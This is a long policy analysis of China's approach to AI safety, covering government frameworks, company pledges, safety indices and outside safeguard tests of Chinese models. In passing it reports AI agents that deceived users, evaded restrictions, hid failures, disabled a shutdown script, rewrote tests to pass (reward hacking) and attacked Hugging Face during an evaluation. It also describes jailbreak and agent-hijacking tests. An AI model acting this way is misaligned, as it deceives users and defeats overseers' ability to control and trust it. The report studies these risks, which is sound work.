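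The leadership had shown much less interest eight months before. At the CAC-organised World Internet Conference in November 2025, an expert committee proposed international emergency plans, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. That month, a government white paper on arms control warned about AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not in its sections on biological, nuclear or cyber threats. Xi's speech suggests that at least some of the experts' concerns had since reached the leadership.

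Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees this as a chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology while cheap American alternatives are scarce. But TC260's framework warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. Xi was therefore endorsing open-source AI even though his government's technical advisers hadn't solved its main safety problem. Schaefer expects officials to respond with more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

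Lu attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged far behind the frontier, their risks seemed remote, and officials thought it enough to regulate applications. As the models caught up, China needed to engage with international concerns to be credible as a global leader. If she is right, official interest depends partly on how close Chinese developers are to the frontier, and it could fade if the gap keeps widening. If officials are reacting to accidents instead, the gap should matter much less, since an American model that escapes could still do damage in China.

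### What "control" means

Chinese leaders have wanted "controllable" (可控) technology for years, but Arcesati points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who calls for controllable AI might want a model that obeys human operators, but might instead want one that never criticises the Party or one that runs on Huawei chips, neither of which has much to do with loss of control.

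Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about severe risks in the 2025 framework, citing additions such as the passages on weapons and on keeping final decisions with humans. They don't claim that these concerns outrank other goals. They judge that China gives development more weight than risk in both words and practice, and they expect control of political content to remain central.

The OhmyNews piece interprets the 2026 framework quite differently. It argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while for China the danger is technology escaping the order of state and society. It cites the framework's concern with illegal ideological content and "cognitive warfare", and emphasizes the clause that lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. In that clause, TC260 accuses certain countries of maliciously cutting off AI supply chains, a trade grievance that few engineers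 elsewhere would consider an AI safety issue.

Yet it is hard to read every mention of control in the same framework as political, because TC260 discusses illegal content, chip supplies and models that don't follow instructions under separate headings. A model disabling its own shutdown script, for example, is unrelated to censorship or Huawei. TC260 clearly understands loss of control in something close to the international sense. Outlook India quotes Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

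Whether the leaders share the drafters' understanding is much less certain. Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. She sees one hint of it in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of human control that also covers preserving people's own judgement and power.

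The political and technical readings overlap more than the dispute implies. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so even a leader who cares only about keeping power has good reason to fear runaway AI. That motive would support shutdown tests and limits on agents, but it would do little to protect foreigners from a Chinese model that caused harm by following the instructions of whoever downloaded it.

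Officials may not have decided how they view AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from spring 2026, Sheehan recalls asking people involved in the second framework what its safety passages meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos then unsettled the debate. Some of his contacts found Chinese officials shaken by it, while others heard that it was just another cyber problem.

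Chinese officials have been more sceptical than American officials of the risk that AI will help people make biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan suggests, tentatively, that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, disagrees in the same interview. He describes the Party as obsessed with worst cases and thinks its officials doubt that AI adds much to what weapon-makers can already do. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing test showing that it does could change their minds. If Sheehan is right, such a test might not be enough, because officials could accept the result and still not expect anyone to use these weapons against China.

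### Money, mandatory standards and agencies

Officials could settle some of this by making sacrifices for one kind of control rather than another. They have already done so for independence from foreign technology. Gewirtz notes that Chinese regulators have stopped labs from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because the purchases would give Washington leverage. The labs lack computing power more than anything else, so this was a major sacrifice. Officials have also made companies bear the burden of political control through the filing system.

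For loss of control, the signs are fewer and newer:

- **Budgets.** Neither CNR nor Xinhua mentions any funding in its account of the 2026 framework. Arcesati thinks the aftermath of Xi's speech will be revealing, because officials could speed up technical safety research or merely tighten their grip on the industry. Money for the research would be good evidence that they are worried about the models themselves.
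- **Mandatory standards.** In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Their policy tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour, and it wants users to keep the final say. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.
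- **Named agencies.** Early in 2026, officials created a working group on technical standards for AI safety. Its leader is Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, which Sheehan counts among the Chinese organisations most concerned with safety. The group can help write tests, but that is a long way from an agency with the authority to stop a dangerous training run.

The draft export controls are harder to interpret. Their references to self-replication and escape seem to reflect concern about loss of control, but when reports of possible restrictions first circulated in the summer, Arcesati pointed out that Beijing might be more worried about losing valuable technology to foreigners. Rules that blocked the export of a dangerous model but left its use in China unrestricted would support her suspicion.

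The agent standard should be a better test of whether officials will make developers guard against loss of control in the technical sense, because developers would have to meet it within China. It would show this by requiring them to prove that an agent obeys a shutdown command and stays inside its test environment. If the standard mostly covers what agents may say and which suppliers' components they may use, officials will still be using "controllable" to mean control over content and supply chains, as they did before.

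## What companies have promised and published

Since 2024, China's leading AI companies have signed several safety pledges that no law required. The pledges cover product safety and frontier safety. Signing such a pledge is better evidence of a company's motives than obeying a rule, provided that the company has to give something up to keep it.

### Two pledges, seven months apart

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters had approached other Chinese developers before the summit. MiniMax and a smaller start-up, 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

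In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws)** | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By dedicated experts before each release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
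| **Thresholds** | Define in advance which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is | Set "realistic" safety baselines |
| **Halting** | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds | No such promise |
| **Transparency** | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and report on how it works in practice | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
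| **Security of weights** | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Weights not mentioned; test infrastructure for security holes and take "appropriate" measures when releasing open-source models |
| **Enforcement** | None | None |

The thresholds are the most important difference between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that no amount of retraining removes the ability. A company that kept the Seoul commitments would already have decided whether this was intolerable, and would have to stop if it was. A company that kept the Chinese ones would have tested the model, put someone in charge of safety and written down a process for handling risks, but it could still publish the model with a warning in the documentation.

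The Chinese text is better on open models. Protecting weights from theft helps only until a developer publishes them, as most Chinese developers do. The signatories' promise to take safety measures when they publish weights addresses the larger risk, although they didn't say what the measures would be.

There was follow-up in China despite the lack of penalties. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked the signatories to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. CAICT pointed them to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as models and planned to compile the best practices. However, a company could presumably ignore the request without much consequence.

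### Are the two industries converging?

Singer reads the Chinese pledge as a sign that developers in both countries are coming to agree on safeguards. Its structure and some of its wording are so close to those of the Seoul commitments that he thinks the drafters copied from them. He thinks China often launches its own version of an international initiative before joining the original, because ideas with Chinese roots last longer in Chinese politics. He also thinks the pledge may preview regulation. Working groups from the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later fed into China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

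The text of the Chinese pledge supports Singer on organisation, testing before release and disclosure, but much less on severe risks. Singer writes that signatories of both pledges promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese companies promised to test models' understanding, reasoning and decisions, and how well they perform in ordinary industries. A developer could do all of that without checking whether its model helps people make weapons. Singer acknowledges that the Chinese pledge lacks red lines. He suggests that they looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, which implies that the drafters saw this kind of safety as a competitive disadvantage.

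China Media Project objects that "safety" in the pledge has the party-state's meaning, which puts political security first. It points out that some signatories also helped draft the content standard, and that the standard had been in preparation since February 2024, so the companies knew in December what the state meant by a safety test. It also found that a model from Zhipu, which regularly sends people to international safety meetings, denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

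This shows how companies behave under the filing system, but the pledge itself contains hardly anything political and does not mention socialist values, national unity or ideology. Most of its promises address poisoned training data, leaked business secrets, insecure servers and unreliable answers, which worry companies that sell software to banks and hospitals.

So neither reading fits the text very well. The signatories mostly promised product safety, which their customers want anyway. They could also count as red-teaming the question banks they already maintain for regulatory filing. Keeping the pledge requires little extra work from a well-run company, so signing it is weak evidence that the company would accept a real sacrifice.

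### Revisions and a pledge on agents

In July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions presented a new version of the pledge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. It is closer to the Seoul commitments because companies now also promise to cooperate internationally, to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields", and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. The Chinese security site Secrss (2025) has the full text.

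The 2024 version included research into "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the closest it came to addressing loss of control. The new version dropped that phrase, perhaps only to shorten the paragraph, and so has more about misuse and less about models that act on their own. It still has no thresholds and no promise to halt.

Five companies that hadn't signed the pledge in 2024 signed the new version, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). CAICT said it would put the pledge into practice through disclosure and testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members launched the new version, is less likely to enforce it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't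 appear set up to test models independently.

Concordia AI reports that 13 companies signed a separate pledge on agents in early February 2026, led by the same industry alliance. Official warnings about the agent OpenClaw began the same week, so the companies must have been working on the subject before OpenClaw caused alarm. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is now in preparation, which fits Singer's idea that the alliance's pledges precede regulation.

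### What the companies have published

A pledge to be transparent is fairly easy to check. The table below records what is publicly known about six developers. A "full set" of severe-risk results covers tests of a model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and of the risk of losing control of it.

| Developer | Frontier safety policy | Severe-risk test results | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
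| **DeepSeek** | None published by June 2026 | No full set; reported tests of hacking and self-replication, unpublished | Promised in 2024 |
| **Alibaba** | None published by June 2026 | No full set; some disclosure about misaligned behaviour | Qwen's model team and Alibaba's security team share the work |
| **Z.ai** | None published by June 2026, despite its Seoul promise | No full set | Promised in 2024 |
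| **Moonshot** | Unclear | No full set | Unclear; did not sign the 2024 pledge |
| **ByteDance** | Unclear | No full set | Promised in 2024; new safety department in autumn 2026 |
| **MiniMax** | Unclear; joined the Seoul commitments in 2025 | No full set | Promised in 2024 |

The finding about severe-risk results comes from a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had results by launch day. The timing matters a lot for open-weight models, because people already have the weights if a warning is published a month later.

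The 3.6 percent figure looks worse than it is, partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted models. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, it didn't apply results for a main model to that model's other versions. A company that published results for its largest model but not for nine smaller versions would score 10 percent. This method lowers the score of Alibaba, which maintains a large family of models, more than that of a start-up with one main model. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. There is no comparable figure for American developers.

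None of the big Chinese developers had released a leading text model with a full set of test results for severe risks, and this can't be an artifact of how the results were counted. The companies may still have run tests. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without disclosing the results.

DeepSeek has published other safety work, including an evaluation of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the company's technical papers show that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. DeepSeek said a "risk control system" had solved the problem. If that system runs on DeepSeek's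 own service, it doesn't protect downloaded copies of R1 unless the people running them build something similar.

DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing a number that makes its product look bad. It has also worked on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a task without doing it, for example by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. This is a frontier safety problem, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well in an evaluation. But customers also don't want to pay for a coding agent that fakes its results, so DeepSeek would have good reason to study reward hacking even if it cared only about selling a better model.

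ByteDance's new safety department is harder to assess. The company can afford one more easily than the start-ups can, and setting one up costs more than signing a pledge. Whether the department changes anything depends on facts that outsiders can't see yet, above all whether it can delay a launch that the product teams want.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded each company in each area. The overall score is an average of their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

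| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| **Z.ai** | D− | 0.88 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| **DeepSeek** | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The index doesn't grade Moonshot, ByteDance or MiniMax. The three Chinese companies it does grade average 0.74 and the five American ones average 1.78, but the scores of two American companies, Anthropic and xAI, differ by about twice that gap. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its safety practices.

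The grades for each area are more informative than the overall grades. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− for current harms, better than Meta's D−. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. They also failed existential safety, as did every other company outside the top three. These results are roughly what one would expect from companies that work on the harms their regulator and customers notice.

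The index's design is somewhat biased. Five of its ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary commitments: the Seoul commitments, a G7 reporting scheme, a European code, a statement on superintelligence and the institute's own questionnaire. The Chinese pledge isn't included. Z.ai filled in the questionnaire, but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't. A company that disagrees with the institute's campaign against superintelligence is also at a disadvantage. These biases wouldn't explain why the three Chinese developers have no published safety framework.

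Chinese law also makes the grades harder to interpret. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than any leadership of their own, and they called leaving the matter to government "complete passivity". But Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers for the previous edition praised China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting for giving its companies firmer accountability in some areas than Western companies had. Both comments are fair, and they describe companies that do what the state requires but show little sign of going further.

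The Future of Life Institute found that four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making the promise depend on what competitors do. In an assurance game, a conditional promise can work if rivals make matching ones, but the Chinese companies in the index have published no thresholds.

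### A framework that companies could borrow

Chinese developers that want risk thresholds can use existing ones. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the nonprofit research institute Shanghai AI Lab released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they intended for developers of general-purpose AI to adopt. Zhang and colleagues describe how it works.

The framework sets yellow and red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from how earlier models improved with size. It then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards. Work on a model well below the yellow line can continue as normal. If a model approaches that line, it needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a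 red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or keep the model from the public.

For biology, one red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers can check how close a model is to this line with existing tests, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research skills. Deciding what score crosses the line is difficult and takes judgment, because a model might answer 80 percent of the questions correctly and still be useless to an amateur in a real laboratory.

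There is no clear sign that any company uses the framework. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework almost a year after this one was released. A company could be following it privately, but much of a threshold's value comes from outsiders knowing about it before the company has a model it is tempted to release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory for frontier developers, which suggests they don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

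The framework makes it harder for a start-up to use the excuse that thresholds are a foreign idea or that nobody in China knows how to write them.

### What Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie have said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, both spoke publicly about artificial general intelligence in 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says that both emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, was arguing for talks with Washington, so she had a reason to stress what the two countries' developers have in common. Her summary is also very general, since almost any AI executive would endorse responsible deployment.

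Liang was more specific in remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that he repeatedly said a chip shortage was holding China back. He needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

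People are usually franker in private, but a founder talking to investors also wants to explain why his company is behind. Transformer quotes Liang's remarks to argue for tighter American export controls, and it quotes nothing from him on safety. In the quoted remarks, he attributes DeepSeek's competitive problem to hardware, not to caution or regulation. If safety work were seriously slowing DeepSeek down, an investor meeting would be a natural place to complain about it. Perhaps safety work takes few of DeepSeek's resources, or perhaps the company, short of chips, does too little of it to notice the burden.

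Z.ai has made at least one promise that outsiders can check. In December 2025 it told the index's compilers that it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial. Six months later it still had an F in that area. Such a plan may take longer than that to write, and American companies with much larger safety teams scored only a D+.

### Why so little is published

Chinese rules partly explain why developers there publish so little about safety. A developer sends its safety assessment to the CAC and has no duty to publish it. CAICT collects details from the companies that signed the pledge, and when it publishes its own test results, it leaves out the companies' names. A company can therefore disclose its safety practices to the state without making them public. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues note that since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers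 to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Different laws now account for some of the difference between what Anthropic and Alibaba publish.

But this explains companies' behavior on content safety much better than on frontier safety. The filing standard has no test for hacking or biological weapons, so a company can fulfil every duty to the CAC and still have no severe-risk test results to hand over. The leading American labs also had safety policies before California's law took effect, as CAICT's use of them as examples shows.

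A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation for the start-ups, since testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes specialists and computing power. But a company needs little of either to write down in advance what would make it stop. Alibaba has two teams working on safety and a large cloud business to pay for them, and it hasn't published a framework either.

Secrecy probably matters more than it used to. American officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, as Xiao describes. A developer that published proof of its model's hacking skills would give them an argument for such measures. DeepSeek's unpublished tests fit this explanation. But these companies also publish detailed technical reports and often the model weights, so anyone can measure what they decline to report. In October 2026 a Beijing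 group called Fangcun AI tested a new DeepSeek model without the company's help, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

The remaining explanation is low priority, and Z.ai is the clearest case. It promised in Seoul to publish a framework focused on severe risks by February 2025. Sixteen months after the deadline it hadn't done so, and it had faced no consequences visible to outsiders. It had a Chinese template from mid-2025, and enough staff and goodwill to answer the index's questionnaire. Companies could withhold sensitive details under the Seoul text, so secrecy is a poor reason for publishing no framework.

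Employees may care about safety even if their company gives it low priority. That priority could change quickly if officials made severe-risk results a condition of filing, though the public might still never see those results.

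## What tests of Chinese models show

Chinese developers publish few test results for severe risks, but most release their models' weights, so outsiders with enough hardware can run the tests themselves. Teaching a model to refuse takes work, so its refusals give some idea of where the developer put its effort, whatever the company has pledged. Most outside tests cover frontier safety, though a few cover product safety or political content.

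Press reports often confuse capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, with safeguard tests, which measure whether it will try when a user asks. A model can attempt to break into a bank when asked, even if it is too weak to succeed.

A model run from downloaded weights keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but lacks the filters on the developer's own service. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals too, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse a model.

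### GLM-5.2 and stated intentions

Two outside groups tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and their results seem to conflict. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

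One CAISI test had a less concerning result. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests CAISI wrote, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and still refused most when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks.

These results are consistent with GLM-5.2 responding more to users' stated intentions than to how dangerous the task is. In an exploit task, the model gets a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Security researchers do this as part of their jobs, and nothing in the task suggests that the user is a criminal. Ten tasks are a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6 percent chance of refusing none of the ten. SaferAI's finding makes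 it less likely that the lack of refusals was due to chance.

CAISI also tested the models on biology and on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For the hijacking test, it built a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents.

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did | Who a failure mostly harms |
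|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | No public attack succeeded; it withstood tailored attacks better than other open-weight models but worse than American closed ones | The customer |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most | Strangers |
| Exploit writing with no stated malice | Refused none | Strangers, if the user is a criminal |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models but far more than American ones | Potentially anyone |

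The hijacking result fits a company that protects its customers first. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests mostly protect people who aren't its customers, but GLM-5.2 tends to refuse dangerous hacking help where Z.ai would lose little business. Hardly any paying customer announces a criminal purpose, whereas refusing all exploit work would drive away security firms. This pattern could mean Z.ai sees stronger safeguards as a competitive disadvantage, or simply that it wants to serve defenders.

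Competition is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biology questions, because Z.ai promotes the model for coding and would presumably lose few customers if it refused them. It seems more likely that Z.ai gave biology safeguards low priority or lacked the biologists to build them. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so some of them may have been useless.

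GLM-5.2 answered fewer biology questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. A Chinese start-up can evidently do better on biology safeguards than its domestic rivals, which makes it harder to blame the weakest results entirely on a shortage of money or chips. DeepSeek's capabilities are better documented than its safeguards. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found them weaker and less cost-effective.

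### Kimi K3: weak safeguards on a weaker model

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. They first published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights, and mention that K3's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. The early tests may therefore have used a hosted copy, in which case the weak safeguards weren't limited to downloaded copies.

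The institutes ran the American models with their filters off to measure the models' full capability. So the joint evaluation compares capability fairly but can't show whether K3's safeguards are worse than the American ones.

K3 was clearly less capable than the strongest models. It scored 32 percent on the exploit benchmark, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 (CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent). The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run code of its choice on the target. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also used a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

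*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes the exploit result as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models may exceed the threat. That is fair for well-defended targets, but K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The odds would be lower against real networks, which have defenders and alarms that the simulated one lacked. UK AISI warns, in a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, that defenders have a short window before today's frontier hacking skills become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, but the warning is the institute's.

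The gap in skill also makes motive harder to judge, because a developer might reasonably spend less on safeguards for a model that can't do the most harmful things. If Moonshot reasoned this way, its safeguards should tighten as its models improve. In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot was curbing cyber offence with Kimi, which would fit that explanation. But the same brief also reported China's new AI export controls, so Moonshot may have been responding to the government.

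The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 does poorly on the hardest exploits. Distillation might also explain some of the missing safeguards, since a developer that collects a rival's useful answers to train on has little reason to collect its refusals. This is speculation, but if it is right, weak safeguards can result from a cheap training method without anyone deciding to skip safety.

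### Tests by Chinese institutions

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and American officials have an interest in finding fault with Chinese models. But CAISI also published favorable results for GLM-5.2, such as its resistance to hijacking. CAICT, a Chinese tester, found the same weaknesses that CAISI did, which is stronger evidence against bias.

In November 2025, CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When people without expertise described an attack in words, they got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for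 a malicious purpose.

CAICT tested no foreign models, so these figures can't show whether Chinese models were worse than others. But CAICT is attached to the ministry that promotes the industry, so it has little reason to exaggerate. It also published the results almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out, so Chinese officials almost certainly knew that coding models would help with attacks.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the main Chinese effort to follow safety over time, tracks models from 15 leading developers in several countries. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only 40 percent of models scored above 80 for safeguards and 20 percent scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in every test. The platform also tested honesty, because a model that misrepresents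 its abilities or intentions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30 percent scored below 50.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Different motives could explain this, but so could a difference in difficulty. Developers know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can check progress with a list of questions. Making an agent honest about its own failures is much harder, as American labs have also found. If Chinese developers' safeguards against misuse were among those that improved, the developers were putting some effort into protecting third parties.

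On 12 August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from a change in method. Such an index can also rise because models become more capable while their safeguards stay the same. The increase is a reason for concern about the technology, but it is poor evidence that Chinese developers suddenly became less careful.

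Agents from Chinese developers have shown some of the behaviour that makes people worry about losing control of AI. According to The Indian Express, Reuters reported in autumn 2026 that, in tests, Chinese agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and hidden failures. Testers had already raised similar concerns about American agents.

The clearest case of treating safety as a shared interest is Shanghai AI Lab, which tests models against the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the lab calls AI safety "a global public good", and it acts on this view by funding tests for loss of control and proposing ways to reduce the risks. However, the lab is a research institute, so it does not lose customers when it finds a danger.

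### Are political limits more reliable?

Outside tests only partly support the idea that Chinese models limit political content much more firmly than dangerous help. Such a difference might be expected because the filing standard requires a 95 percent refusal rate for banned questions but has no test for hacking or biology.

EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) scores GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series. EuroSafeAI, a Zurich group that works on AI safety for democracy, gave the model 96 for resisting political manipulation, propaganda and information control, 82 for "anti-authoritarian alignment", 73 for human rights and 0 for resisting historical revisionism. The overall score of 63 matches the plain average of the four, so it doesn't show how widely they vary.

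The category covers disputed events in several countries, so the zero isn't simply a measure of Chinese censorship. A model could fail by repeating Beijing's account of Chinese history or by agreeing with a user's revisionist claims about any country's history. The 96 also suggests that GLM-5 doesn't readily produce propaganda on request. A score of exactly zero may partly reflect how EuroSafeAI marks the answers.

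Zhipu's 2025 model gave China Media Project a stock reply to a harmless question about Uyghur culture, apparently because of the subject, whereas its successor, GLM-5.2, helped with exploits as long as the request wasn't openly malicious. If this pattern holds generally, developers have taught their models to consider more than a user's wording in politics but not in hacking. A few questions to the first model and ten tasks for the second aren't enough to establish that.

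The difference may be small for plainly forbidden requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, much as the filing standard expects a model to refuse most banned questions. CAICT's refusal rates of less than 40 percent are not directly comparable with the standard's 95 percent, because they come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards, which the standard's banned questions need not include. A model that passed the standard might do just as badly if someone attacked its political limits with equal skill.

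A company can add keyword filters to its own chatbot's trained refusals, so users in China probably face stricter political limits than people who run the downloaded weights abroad. The company may also filter requests about weapons. Comparing the chatbot's political filters with the downloaded model's hacking refusals would therefore exaggerate the gap between limits on political requests and limits on dangerous ones. A fair comparison would test one model with equally blunt political and dangerous requests, in both Chinese and English, on the developer's service and on the downloaded weights.

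Chinese and foreign testers also test for different things. CAICT observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, whereas Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, includes compliance with regulation in its comparison of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. A Chinese developer that trains its models for domestic tests will tend to do worse on American ones, even if it works as hard on safety as American developers do.

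### The fair comparison is with Western open models

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed American models reflects the choice facing someone who wants to misuse a model. But it is an unfair way to compare national attitudes to safety, because an American company that released its model's weights would also lose control of its filters.

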